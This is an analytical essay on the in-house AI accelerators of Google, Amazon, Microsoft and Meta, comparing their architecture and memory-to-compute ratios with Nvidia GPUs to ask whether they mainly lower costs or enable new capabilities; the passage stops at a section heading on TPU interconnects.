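# Hyperscalers' in-house AI chips: a price lever against Nvidia or a source of new capabilities

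## The chips, the buyers and the argument

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are called hyperscalers because they run data centres on the largest scale. All four design their own artificial intelligence (AI) chips and also buy AI chips in very large numbers from Nvidia, the largest supplier. Observers disagree about what the companies gain from designing their own. Some think the in-house chips do much the same work as Nvidia's and matter mainly because they save money, either by replacing purchases or by helping the companies negotiate lower prices. Others think a chip designed around its owner's models could make new kinds of computing possible.

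### What an AI chip does

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor specialised for the huge amount of parallel arithmetic that AI models require. The model behind a chatbot consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called weights, arranged in tables called matrices. Running the model means multiplying these weights by numbers that represent the user's text. An AI chip does many thousands of these multiplications at a time, while an ordinary processor does only a few. The best-known AI chips are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), named after the image-drawing chips they descend from.

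Training is the search for good weights. The developer feeds the model text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats this for weeks on thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results. Inference, which means running the finished model, leaves the weights unchanged and has two phases.

In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once. It applies each weight it fetches from memory to hundreds or thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), so its speed is limited by how fast it can do arithmetic. In decode, the model produces its answer one token at a time, and for each new token the chip has to fetch the weights again, along with the intermediate results stored for the conversation so far. It does little arithmetic on each number it fetches, so memory speed becomes the limit.

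Amazon's open model Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights and uses 55 billion of them for each token, according to Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. If each weight takes up one byte, every token requires reading 55 gigabytes. Amazon's Trainium3 chip reads 4.9 terabytes a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)*, so on one chip the reading alone would take about 11 milliseconds and limit a single conversation to about 90 tokens a second. The full 1.1 terabytes of weights doesn't fit in one Trainium3's 144 gigabytes of memory, so operators have to spread the weights over several chips, which also makes generation faster because the chips read at the same time.

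That memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers stack and place right beside the processor. It is the most expensive component of an AI chip, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of it, as the research group Epoch AI explains in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

### Who designs and makes the chips

A merchant chip is one made for sale to any buyer, such as a GPU from Nvidia or its smaller rival AMD. An in-house chip is one that a hyperscaler designs, or has another firm design, for its own data centres. Trade writers often call in-house chips "custom ASICs" (application-specific integrated circuits). The distinction has recently become less clear. Google's infrastructure chief, Vahdat (2026), wrote in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* that Google's chips have nearly 100 outside customers, some of whom install them in their own buildings. Amazon, which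 has so far rented out its Trainium chips through its cloud service, will begin selling Trainium3 outright in 2027. But both companies first made their chips for their own data centres, and most of the chips still go there.

No hyperscaler produces a chip alone. The hyperscaler decides what the chip should do and designs some or all of the core. A specialist firm, usually Broadcom or Marvell, helps turn that into a design that a factory can manufacture. Tom's Hardware put the two firms' combined share of this business at roughly 95%. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, then fabricates the chip and joins it to its HBM. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in the same factories, so a hyperscaler that replaces an Nvidia chip with its own still has to compete for TSMC's capacity, as well as pay several suppliers. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had secured about 60% of the capacity for joining processors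 to memory, Broadcom 15% and AMD 11%.

By the end of 2025, the five largest designers of AI chips had shipped roughly 20 million of them. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia accounted for about half of the units and over 66% of the computing capacity, with Google second by volume. Shipments of in-house chips are growing faster, from a smaller base. One projection for 2026 is that they will rise by 44.6%, compared with 16.1% for merchant GPUs.

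### The four programmes

Google's TPU (tensor processing unit) is the oldest of these chips. Google first designed it more than a decade ago for voice recognition and translation, and now uses it to train and run its Gemini models. The current eighth generation has four versions. Google introduced the 8t, for training, and the 8i, for inference, in April 2026, and added the 8tx and 8i Max in November; the 8i Max puts two chips in one package for work with very long inputs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*.

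Annapurna Labs, a chip designer that Amazon bought in 2015, designs Amazon's Trainium chips, which both train and run models despite their name. Trainium3 has been generally available since December 2025. A new system, Trainium3SR, pairs it with a second chip for decode, and Amazon opened the system to a limited group of customers in December 2026, as Dotson (2026) reported in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*. Trainium4 should reach production in the second half of 2027.

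Microsoft's Maia is an inference chip. Maia 200, in service since January 2026, runs OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models and Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Microsoft presented its successor, Maia 300, in Borkar and Dighe's *Deep dive into Azure Maia 300 architecture* (2026). The company plans to make Maia the main inference system for its own products from 2027, in installations that draw several gigawatts of power, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026).

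Meta's MTIA (Meta Training and Inference Accelerator) started with a narrower job, running the ranking and recommendation models that choose which ads and posts people see, as Rijo (2026) describes in *Explaining MTIA*. The MTIA 300, which Meta engineers Krishnamurthy and Bland (2026) describe in *MTIA 300*, is built to train such models. The MTIA 450, code-named Arke, is due in data centres in the first half of 2027 and is meant for general inference.

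All four companies still buy from Nvidia. Matt Garman, who heads Amazon's cloud business, AWS, said in December 2026 that AWS would install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over the next two years (Haranas, 2026). Meta agreed in February 2026 to take "millions" of Nvidia's chips. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said the company will keep buying from both Nvidia and AMD, and Google rents Nvidia GPUs to its cloud customers alongside TPUs.

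### The argument in four steps

The case for seeing in-house chips as a way to pay less runs as follows.

1. In-house chips share their basic architecture with GPUs. Both have matrix units (the circuits that multiply matrices), HBM beside them, and fast links that let many chips work together.
2. They therefore run the same models.
3. Their value to their owners therefore lies in lower cost, since they compute nothing that a GPU could not.
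4. Part of that value comes from negotiation. A company with a chip of its own can threaten to buy fewer from Nvidia, and so obtain better terms.

Good evidence supports the second step. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has committed to using up to a million TPUs. By October 2025 it was also using about 500,000 Trainium2 chips at a site in Indiana. OpenAI's models, which were originally developed on Nvidia GPUs, now also run on Maia.

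"The same models" can mean two things, however, and the argument uses both. Step 3 requires only that GPUs can run whatever in-house chips run, so it holds even if in-house chips are good for just a few tasks. Step 4 requires that in-house chips can take over a good part of the work for which the company would otherwise buy GPUs, because otherwise the threat to buy fewer isn't credible. A chip that can serve only advertising models gives a company little bargaining power when buying hardware to train a chatbot.

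Christopher Cytera, a semiconductor executive writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), comes closest to making the whole argument. He calls in-house chips "cost and bargaining levers" that will complement Nvidia's GPUs without replacing them. He also thinks Nvidia's chips and its CUDA programming software remain unavoidable. These claims are somewhat in tension, because a supplier has less reason to make concessions to a buyer who cannot avoid it. Cytera's answer, as far as he gives one, is that a TPU reduces Google's dependence "at the margin". Google could shift some of its purchases, and Nvidia may care about losing them. Google's leverage then depends on how much of its purchasing it could shift.

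Ben Bajarin of the consultancy Creative Strategies accepts the first three steps but doubts the fourth, at least as an explanation of the hyperscalers' motives. In *Understanding Hyperscaler Custom ASIC Strategy* (2025), he argued that GPUs can be programmed to do everything custom chips do and more, but that custom chips give hyperscalers more work per watt and a lower total cost of ownership (TCO), which covers purchase, power, housing and upkeep. He did not believe that relying less on Nvidia was the main or original aim. He may well be right about the history, but a chip built for efficiency can still be useful in a later negotiation. Bajarin also doubted that in-house chips would spread to outside customers, but Google's customer list and Amazon's sales plans have since made that view outdated.

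The owners also talk about cost. Meta cancelled Olympus, a planned chip that would have both trained and run models. Yee Jiun Song, a vice-president of engineering at Meta, explained that if such a chip cost about 30% more, the premium would be wholly unacceptable at a scale of several gigawatts, according to 杨's Chinese-language report, *Meta自研AI芯片明年上半年部署，旨在降低成本，减少对英伟达依赖*. Meta gave up a more versatile chip partly to save money, which is roughly what one would expect from step 3.

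Opponents of the argument begin by disputing step 1. Xie and colleagues regard Trainium as a chip designed from the ground up for machine learning, and say their measurements support its design. Amazon also says that such designs have significantly better performance and efficiency than general-purpose chips. But both go on to claim that Trainium's advantage is performance per dollar, and Xie and colleagues find Trainium3 ahead of Nvidia's GB300 on that measure. It is therefore possible to reject step 1 and still reach step 3.

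Speed is a harder objection to the view that in-house chips are a price lever. According to Dotson, Ergo produces 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 with the decode chip added. A customer who needs an answer in one second instead of five may see that as a new capability rather than a lower price. But Amazon is new to this type of chip, so even a real gain in speed does not necessarily come from designing in-house.

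### Three meanings of "price lever"

People who describe in-house chips as a lever on price have at least three different benefits in mind, and often do not say which.

One benefit of an in-house chip is that it can win the hyperscaler a discount from Nvidia, which charges less per GPU or adds something of value to the deal because the hyperscaler could go elsewhere. In principle this works even if the chip never goes into production, as long as Nvidia believes it is a real alternative.

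Another is avoiding Nvidia's margin. Nvidia sells its chips for far more than they cost to make, and a company that supplies itself keeps part of the difference. Xie and colleagues quote Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos: "your margin is my opportunity." The company saves only on chips that it installs and keeps busy, but the saving doesn't require Nvidia to cut its prices.

The last is assured supply. Leaders of most of the major AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can get. Verdict, a business technology publication, describes in-house chips as a way to depend less on outside suppliers and to shield the buyer from price swings. This helps with the quantity and timing of supply, and only indirectly with price. In-house chips give the hyperscaler a second way to get supply, but the assurance is incomplete because both kinds of chip depend on TSMC and the three memory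 makers.

An invented example shows how much the three can differ. Suppose a company needs 100 units of computing and Nvidia charges $10 million for each. The company builds 30 units itself at $7 million each, saving $90 million. If Nvidia then takes 5% off the other 70 units because the company might build more, the company saves another $35 million. But if Nvidia can deliver only 80 units at any price, the company's own chips supply 20 that it could not have bought. Their value depends on what the company can earn with them, which may be much more than either saving. An accountant could find the avoided margin in the company's books. The discount is harder to establish, because contracts with Nvidia are confidential and nobody can observe what the company would have paid without its own chip.

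"Capability" is also ambiguous. It can mean a computation that no existing chip could perform at a realistic cost or speed, a familiar computation done much faster, or a more able AI model that a developer can afford to train because computing has become cheaper. In the third case the lower price creates the capability, so the two sides of the dispute are partly describing the same thing.

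## What GPUs and in-house chips have in common

The first step of the argument is that in-house chips share their basic architecture with GPUs. We can check this by following one matrix multiplication through an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU and an Amazon Trainium chip. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in a language model, so differences in how the chips handle it would matter most.

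### One multiplication on three chips

To multiply a matrix of inputs by a matrix of weights, a chip takes a row of the first and a column of the second, multiplies them number by number and adds up the products. The sum is one number in the result, and the chip repeats this for each pairing of row and column. A weight matrix of 16,384 by 4,096 numbers, at two bytes each, takes up 128 mebibytes (MiB), which would fill the on-chip memory of Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU. Software therefore cuts the matrix into tiles of, for example, 128 by 128 numbers, which the chip works through in turn.

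On a TPU, a direct memory access (DMA) unit copies tiles of weights and inputs from HBM into VMEM, a smaller and much faster on-chip memory. The tiles then go to the matrix unit (MXU). On many TPUs, the MXU multiplies an 8-by-128 piece of the inputs by a 128-by-128 piece of the weights every eight clock cycles, according to *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*, an online textbook by Google DeepMind researchers. A vector unit handles other operations, such as applying a simple function to each number in the result, and the results go back to HBM. The DMA unit fetches the next tile while the MXU works on the current one.

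The MXU is a systolic array, a grid of small calculating cells that pass numbers to their neighbours on each clock cycle. Each cell first loads one weight and keeps it. The inputs then enter from the side and move across the grid, one cell per cycle. Each cell multiplies the input passing through it by its weight, adds the running total from the cell above, and passes the new total down. The finished sums come out at the bottom.

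A two-by-two grid of cells might hold the weights 2 and 4 in its top row and 3 and 1 in its bottom row, with the input 5 entering the top row and 7 the bottom. The first cell computes 5 × 2 = 10 and passes the result down. The cell below multiplies 7 by 3, adds the 10 and outputs 31. Meanwhile, the 5 moves one cell to the right, where it is multiplied by 4 to give 20, and the cell below adds 7 × 1 to make 27. The chip fetches each input once and uses it twice. A 128-by-128 grid uses each input 128 times per fetch, and when the grid is full, all 16,384 cells multiply and add on every cycle.

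Trainium's matrix unit, the Tensor Engine, is also a systolic array, and data reaches it by nearly the same route. *Axon* (Kothari, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on generating fast Trainium programs automatically, describes the path through a NeuronCore, the chip's basic computing unit. DMA engines copy tiles from HBM into an on-chip memory called the state buffer. The Tensor Engine holds one tile still and streams the other past it. Its output goes to a small separate memory, the partial sum buffer, which adds up the contributions of successive tiles. Vector and scalar engines do the remaining operations, and the DMA engines copy the result back to HBM. The first Trainium had two NeuronCores, while Trainium2 and Trainium3 have eight.

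An Nvidia GPU splits the multiplication among many more cores. The H100, from 2022, has 132 cores, called streaming multiprocessors (SMs), according to *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026), a summary of the textbook's chapter on GPUs. Tiles move from HBM through a cache that serves all the SMs, then into a single SM's shared memory, and then into its four matrix units, which Nvidia calls Tensor Cores. Each cycle, a Tensor Core multiplies two blocks of roughly 8 by 8 numbers. Simpler circuits called CUDA cores then do the job of the TPU's vector unit, and the SM writes the result back to HBM.

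The textbook's diagram of a GPU comes with the remark "Note how much this looks like a TPU!" The table below starts from the matching parts listed in the textbook's GPU chapter and adds Trainium's parts and the links between chips.

| Job | Nvidia GPU | Google TPU | Amazon Trainium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds weights and working data | HBM | HBM | HBM |
| Holds the tiles in use | Shared memory (SMEM) | VMEM | State buffer (SBUF) |
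| Multiplies matrices | Tensor Core | MXU | Tensor Engine |
| Does the remaining arithmetic | CUDA cores | Vector unit (VPU) | Vector and Scalar Engines |
| Core that contains these units | Streaming multiprocessor (SM) | TensorCore | NeuronCore |
| Links chips together | NVLink | ICI | NeuronLink |

The names are misleading, because Nvidia's Tensor Core is a matrix unit and Google's TensorCore is the whole core around one. The chips differ most in how they organise the work. An H100 has 528 units that can each follow their own instructions, while Google's TPU v5p has 8. When a GPU has to wait for memory, it switches to another group of threads, whereas programs for TPUs and Trainium schedule the copying of data in advance. Kothari and colleagues consider this a substantial difference for anyone writing software, though the multiplication goes through the same stages.

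### Arithmetic and memory bandwidth

Two chips can have the same parts in very different proportions. A chip with a very large matrix unit and slow memory would do well at prefill but badly at decode. Engineers can compare these proportions using the roofline model, a standard way to estimate how fast a program can run on a given chip.

The model uses arithmetic intensity, which is the number of arithmetic operations a program performs for each byte it moves from memory. A program can't exceed the chip's peak arithmetic rate, and it can't calculate with data that hasn't arrived, so:

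attainable speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

The two limits meet at the chip's balance point, where intensity equals peak speed divided by bandwidth. Below this point memory bandwidth limits performance, and above it the matrix unit does. The formula isn't specific to one kind of chip, and OpenXLA's *Roofline Model Tool*, from the open-source project that develops Google's TPU compiler, applies it to both TPUs and GPUs.

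Programs differ enormously in intensity. Multiplying two lists of two-byte numbers pair by pair and adding up the products takes about two operations for every four bytes read. That is an intensity of one half, however long the lists are, according to the textbook's chapter *All About Rooflines*. Matrix multiplication can reach a higher intensity because the chip can reuse the numbers it fetches. Suppose B tokens, each represented by D numbers, are multiplied by a D-by-F weight matrix. The chip performs 2BDF operations and moves 2(BD + DF + BF) bytes. If B is much smaller than D and F, nearly all of those bytes are weights, so the intensity is about 2BDF / 2DF, or B. With two-byte numbers, a chip's balance point is therefore also roughly the number of tokens that must share each weight to keep the matrix unit busy.

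The next table gives the balance points of eight chips, calculated from their makers' specifications. The GPU figures come from Nvidia's H100 datasheet, *HGX Platform* page and *DGX B200 Technical Specifications* (2026), except the B300's bandwidth, which comes from Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator competing directly against Blackwell Ultra*. The TPU figures come from Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*, and the figures for both Trainiums come from AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture*. BF16 is a two-byte number format, FP8 is a one-byte format, and a TFLOPS is a trillion operations a second. All the figures use "dense" rates. Chipmakers often advertise a higher "sparse" rate, which a chip reaches only if a fixed share of the weights are zero and it can skip them. The H100's sparse BF16 rate is 1,979 TFLOPS, twice its dense rate.

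| Chip | BF16 peak (TFLOPS) | HBM bandwidth (TB/s) | BF16 operations per byte | FP8 peak (TFLOPS) | FP8 operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 3.35 | 295 | 1,979 | 591 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 8.0 | 281 | 4,500 | 563 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,250 | 8.0 | 281 | 4,500 | 563 |
| Google TPU v5p | 459 | 2.77 | 166 | 459 | 166 |
| Google Trillium (v6e) | 918 | 1.64 | 560 | 918 | 560 |
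| Google Ironwood (TPU7x) | 2,307 | 7.38 | 313 | 4,614 | 625 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 667 | 2.9 | 230 | 1,299 | 448 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 671 | 4.9 | 137 | 2,517 | 514 |

In BF16, five of the eight chips have balance points between 230 and 313 FLOPs per byte. Trainium3's is low because, compared with Trainium2, Amazon raised the bandwidth by 70% and doubled the FP8 peak but left the BF16 peak almost unchanged. In FP8, Trainium3 falls within the range of the other chips. Trillium is a real exception because it has a lot of compute for its memory bandwidth. Nvidia's own chips also vary. The H200 combines the H100's compute with faster memory, which lowers the balance point from 295 to 206, a larger gap than the one between Trainium2 and Ironwood.

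Google's eighth-generation TPUs suggest that the ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth depends more on the job than on the company. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives peaks for the training chip, TPU 8t, and the inference chip, TPU 8i, in FP4, a half-byte format. These work out at about 1,930 operations per byte for the 8t and about 1,174 for the 8i. On the same basis, Nvidia's B200 comes to 1,125 and its B300 to about 1,690, so the 8i is much closer to the B200 than to the 8t. At the Hot Chips conference, Google's engineers attributed the difference between their two chips to inference needing more memory bandwidth for each unit of arithmetic, according to ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

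The spread from 137 to 560 is narrow compared with the range of workloads. A single conversation in decode has an intensity of about 1, so it can use at most 0.3% of the BF16 peak on Ironwood or an H100, 0.4% on Trainium2 and 0.7% on Trainium3. At the other end, multiplying two square matrices with 4,096 rows each has an intensity of about 1,365, which is enough to keep the matrix unit busy on every chip in the table. For most work, the chips therefore run into the same limit, but at intermediate intensities the limits can differ. A server handling 200 conversations at once would be limited by arithmetic on Trainium3 in BF16 and by bandwidth on Ironwood.

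Larger batches don't remove the memory limit altogether, because conversations can share the weights but not their stored intermediate results (the key-value cache). In their review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, Patel and Singh (2026) conclude that the part of decode that uses this cache is limited by bandwidth on essentially all current accelerators, whatever the batch size.

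The similar ratios are weaker evidence of a common design than they may seem. All these chips use HBM from the same three manufacturers and have to run the same kind of model, so designers working independently might well arrive at similar proportions. Chips with similar ratios can also differ widely in compute and bandwidth. A B200 has 3.4 times the peak BF16 throughput of a Trainium2 and 2.8 times its memory bandwidth, yet their balance points differ by only about a fifth.

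Whether data transfer or arithmetic limits speed also depends on which memory the data comes from. The textbook gives the example of TPU v5e, an older inference chip whose VMEM supplies data about 22 times as fast as its HBM. Arithmetic becomes the limit when 271 tokens share the weights if those are in HBM, but only 11, or about 20 in practice, if they are already in VMEM. VMEM is usually too small to hold the weights, which is why some chip designers have dropped HBM and spread the weights over a large amount of on-chip memory.

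### Five generations of the TPU

A chip takes two to three years to design, manufacture and install, and AI models can change a good deal in that time. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the block diagram of TPU v2, the first of five generations of training chips from 2017 to 2025, still holds for the last. When Google began building TPUs, sceptics had expected such specialised chips to become outdated quickly.

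The models changed far more than the chip did. In 2016, simple networks called multilayer perceptrons made up 61% of Google's AI workload. Researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, when TPU v2 was already in service. Transformers accounted for 21% of Google's production workload by early 2019 and 74% of the work on its training TPUs in 2026. Recurrent networks, once common, have fallen below 0.5%. Google settled the layout of TPU v2 before it could have planned for Transformers, but the layout suited them because they, like the earlier networks, consist mainly of matrix multiplications.

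What Google did change was mostly the number and size of the parts:

| | TPU v2 (2017) | Ironwood (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| TensorCores | 2 | 2 |
| Matrix units | 2, each 128 × 128 | 4, each 256 × 256 |
| On-chip memory (VMEM) | 32 MiB | 128 MiB |
| HBM capacity | 16 GiB | 192 GiB |
| HBM bandwidth | 700 GB/s | 7,300 GB/s |
| BF16 peak | 46 TFLOPS | 2,307 TFLOPS |

From TPU v2 to Ironwood, peak BF16 throughput rose about fifty times and memory bandwidth about ten times, so the balance point rose from 66 operations per byte to more than 300. As a result, the two chips behave quite differently even though they share a block diagram. A batch of 100 tokens would have kept TPU v2's matrix units busy but would leave Ironwood's idle most of the time. The diagram is also too coarse to show that Ironwood has two compute dies in one package, FP8 arithmetic and circuits that test for faulty calculations.

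Jouppi and colleagues list, in order of importance, six early decisions that lasted and that other designers' later training chips share: systolic arrays, narrow number formats that favour range over precision, HBM, fast dedicated links between chips, software-controlled on-chip memory, and vector units. An Nvidia GPU has close counterparts to five of these and a partial counterpart to software-controlled memory, since each SM's shared memory works alongside an automatic cache.

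All four authors work for Google, and a list of features that other companies adopted is bound to make the field look uniform. But they also write that, to their knowledge, only TPUs have SparseCores, which are small processors for irregular memory access, or use optical switches to connect chips within the machine. The number of processors per chip also varies between designs, from 2 to at least 1,472.

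The pattern has mostly continued in the eighth generation. ServeTheHome called the block diagram of TPU 8t "very similar to past designs". TPU 8i departs further from Ironwood. Google tripled the on-chip memory to 384 MB and replaced the four SparseCores with a single engine that combines results from different cores, but it kept the matrix units, vector units and HBM.

### How GPUs came to resemble TPUs

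GPUs and in-house chips were much less alike ten years ago. The first TPU, which Google announced in 2016, ran neural networks with 30 times the performance per watt of the GPUs of the day, according to Jouppi and colleagues. Those GPUs had no matrix units and multiplied matrices on the same general-purpose circuits they used for graphics.

Nvidia added matrix units, called Tensor Cores, with the V100 in 2017, and they now provide most of its chips' arithmetic capacity. On an H100, the Tensor Cores supply 990 TFLOPS in BF16 and the CUDA cores supply 66, so a program that doesn't multiply matrices can use only a small fraction of that capacity. On the B200, Nvidia gave each SM an additional 256 kilobytes of memory for the Tensor Cores' running totals, which no longer fit in the existing storage. Trainium has a partial sum buffer for the same purpose.

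Google and Nvidia have each adopted number formats that the other supported first. Google introduced BF16 with TPU v2 after finding that neural networks need a wide range of values more than they need precision. BF16 uses 8 of its 16 bits for the exponent, which sets the range, and 7 for the fraction, while the older standard format, FP16, uses 5 and 10. Nvidia's V100 lacked BF16, but the next generation, the A100, supported it. Nvidia was first to support narrower formats, with FP8 in the H100 three years before Google's Ironwood and FP4 in the B200 before TPU 8t.

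Nvidia has also begun to remove what AI doesn't need. Scientific simulations often depend on FP64, a very precise eight-byte number format. According to Nvidia's specifications, replacing eight B200s with eight B300s cuts a system's FP64 rate from 296 TFLOPS to 10, while its dense FP4 rate rises from 72,000 TFLOPS to 108,000. The change helps buyers who serve chatbots at the expense of those who model the weather. It also weakens Bajarin's point about the versatility of GPUs. They can still be programmed for other work, but they are becoming slower at it relative to AI work.

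It is hard to say how much of this convergence was imitation. Nvidia's first matrix units reached the market in the same year as TPU v2, and chips take so long to design that Nvidia must have started on the V100 before it could study Google's training chip. Both companies were looking for faster ways to multiply matrices. Whatever the cause, the convergence leaves fewer kinds of AI computing that one chip does well and the other badly.

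### From similar parts to substitutes

Chips with quite different designs, including some without HBM, also run ordinary language models, so step 2 of the argument doesn't strictly depend on similar architecture. The best evidence for step 2 is still that Anthropic and OpenAI already run their models on both kinds of chip. The shared architecture helps explain why this works and gives some reason to expect that it will work for later models. A new kind of model that consists mainly of large matrix multiplications should suit all of these chips, as the Transformer did. If researchers moved to models built on some other operation, GPUs and TPUs would both lose most of their advantage, and their remaining differences would matter more.

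The comparison so far has covered TPUs and Trainium, and the other two hyperscalers' chips fit it less well. Kothari and colleagues describe Meta's MTIA and Microsoft's Maia as "many-core" chips that divide up work in a fundamentally different way from Trainium, and say their own tool would therefore need rethinking before it could produce programs for either. The difference is in how software has to control the chips, and it doesn't mean they can't do the same calculations. Still, in-house chips vary more than the tables above suggest, and Maia may be about as far from a TPU as a GPU is.

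An in-house chip can substitute for a GPU without performing as well. Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* put the raw computing power per socket of Nvidia's competing HBM4 chip at roughly three times that of TPU 8t. It also noted that the 8t's memory is 11.5% slower than Ironwood's, apparently because Google gave up some speed to improve manufacturing yield and cut costs. Buyers can make up for slower chips by installing more of them, as long as the price, the electricity and the links between chips allow it.

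Similar chips can also differ in what their work costs. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reported up to 50% better performance per dollar on TPUs. We would expect a gap of that size between chips with matching parts if step 3 of the argument is right.

GPUs and in-house chips may differ most in ease of use. *NeuronMLP* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to speed up two successive matrix multiplications on a first-generation Trainium with fusion, a common optimisation in which the chip uses an intermediate result at once instead of sending it to HBM and fetching it back. The two multiplications took 1.57 milliseconds when run separately and 18.06 milliseconds in a straightforward fused version. Each NeuronCore's 24-megabyte state buffer was too small to hold the intermediate result for a full row of output, so the fused program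 kept recalculating the same values, doing four times the arithmetic and moving more than ten times as much data.

Trainium's Tensor Engine also requires the tile it holds in place to arrive transposed (with rows and columns swapped), so a poorly designed program spends a lot of time rearranging data. Song and colleagues redesigned the fused program around both constraints and compressed the weights slightly. The resulting program ran, on average, 1.35 times as fast as Amazon's own matrix multiplication program.

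Kothari and colleagues found an even larger effect of software. Their tool searches for different ways to do the same calculation and tests them on the chip. Its programs ran up to 3.7 times as fast as those from Amazon's standard compiler for single operations, and up to 19 times as fast for sequences of operations, on the same Trainium hardware. The larger gain is several times the difference in peak speed between a Trainium2 and a B200. A company that moves a model to an in-house chip can therefore lose far more speed through untuned software than through the chip's lower peak speed.

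## Where the designs differ

The argument that in-house chips differ meaningfully from GPUs depends on features that a block diagram omits or barely shows: the width of the matrix unit, the network between chips, and small specialized units. Any of these could, in principle, allow a computation that GPUs can't perform at a realistic cost. They could also just make some computations cheaper and others more expensive, in which case step 3 of the argument would still hold. Most of the evidence comes from TPUs, the best documented of the in-house chips.

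### The width of the matrix unit

From TPU v2 to the fifth generation, the TPU's matrix unit was a grid of 128 by 128 cells. With Trillium, Google enlarged the grid to 256 by 256, quadrupling the number of cells. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) write in *TPUv7*, another SemiAnalysis report, that Trillium has twice the peak speed of TPU v5p on a similar area of silicon and draws much less power. They attribute the gain in speed to the larger grid.

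A matrix narrower than the grid wastes some of the grid's cells. The compiler fills the empty places with zeros, called padding, and the cells holding them take up time without adding to the result. In a two-by-two grid, a weight matrix with only one column would waste half the cells.

This happens mainly in attention, the part of a Transformer that relates each token to earlier ones. Attention is divided into "heads" that work in parallel, and each head represents a token by a short list of numbers. The length of that list is the head dimension. Each head needs two matrix multiplications, one to score how relevant the earlier tokens are and one to combine information from them. In both, one side of the matrix in the grid is only as long as the head dimension, while the other grows with the text. For head dimensions up to the width of the grid, therefore:

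highest possible share of peak speed = head dimension / grid width

With a head dimension of 128 on a 256-wide grid, 128 × 256 = 32,768 of the 65,536 cells do useful work, or 50%.

| Head dimension | Limit on a 128-wide grid | Limit on a 256-wide grid |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 50% | 25% |
| 128 | 100% | 50% |
| 256 | 100% | 100% |

Ibarra and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3 8B as a model with a head dimension of 128, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss as one with 64. They write that a GPU loses almost no performance at 64 because its matrix units work on small tiles.

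The limit applies only to the attention multiplications, so the whole model slows down by less. Suppose those multiplications make up 20% of a model's arithmetic and the job would take 100 seconds on a chip with no padding. At a 50% limit, those 20 seconds become 40 and the job takes 120. At 25%, they become 80 and the job takes 160. Decode may slow down even less, since the matrix unit is idle much of the time while data loads from memory.

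Padding can also waste memory, but software can sometimes prevent it. Google's software for open models stored some models' key-value caches in half-empty tiles. Ibarra and colleagues report that a new layout doubled the usable cache and raised throughput by 16.5% with 128 requests running at once, though it made each token about 3% slower at light loads.

The wide grid is therefore unlikely to be a new capability, since a GPU can do the same multiplications whether or not a model's dimensions fit the grid. It gives Google low-cost arithmetic when the dimensions fit, but part of its capacity is wasted when they don't.

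### Models shaped to fit a chip

Developers can also avoid padding by choosing dimensions that suit the chip. In Sequoia's podcast interview *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, the research firm's founder argued that the largest gains in AI come from designing the model, the software and the chip together.

Patel's main example was the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides some of its layers into many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Patel said DeepSeek chose the dimensions of V3's experts to suit Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100, and the dimensions of V4's experts to suit both Huawei's chip and Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after Hopper. According to Patel, TPUs therefore run DeepSeek's models badly, but they do very well on other models that run poorly on Nvidia's chips.

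Patel also described OpenAI's models as sparser than Anthropic's, meaning that they use a smaller share of their weights for each token. Patel said that using TPUs could be "a terrible decision" for OpenAI, given how its models were developing, and that training on GPUs could be equally bad for Anthropic and Google. Patel gave no measurements for either judgement.

If Patel is right, "they run the same models" needs a qualification, because a model can cost much more to run on one chip than on the other. Ibarra and colleagues say that a model whose dimensions suit the TPU takes weeks of tuning, while one whose dimensions don't suit it needs new low-level programs before it can match a GPU. Google's engineers have nonetheless run DeepSeek's V3 on TPUs, and they saved about 80 microseconds in each of 58 layers by merging two exchanges of data between chips. At least some of the performance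 gap comes from software that nobody has tuned yet.

Patel suggested that three separate twofold improvements, which would normally multiply to eightfold, can reach a hundredfold when developers design all the layers together. The hundredfold figure was an illustration. A gain that large would come close to a new capability if only companies with their own chips could get it, but in Patel's best example, DeepSeek got its gains by fitting a model to a chip that Nvidia sells to anyone. Patel said OpenAI has likewise fitted its models first to Hopper and then to Blackwell.

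A hyperscaler can also change the chip to suit the model, which DeepSeek couldn't do with Nvidia's chips. This advantage is real but slow to arrive, because new chips take years to reach data centres. A more immediate benefit, according to Jouppi and colleagues, is that Google can have tuned models ready the day a new TPU enters service, while outside developers have to wait for a chip's official release.

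### A torus of 9,216 chips

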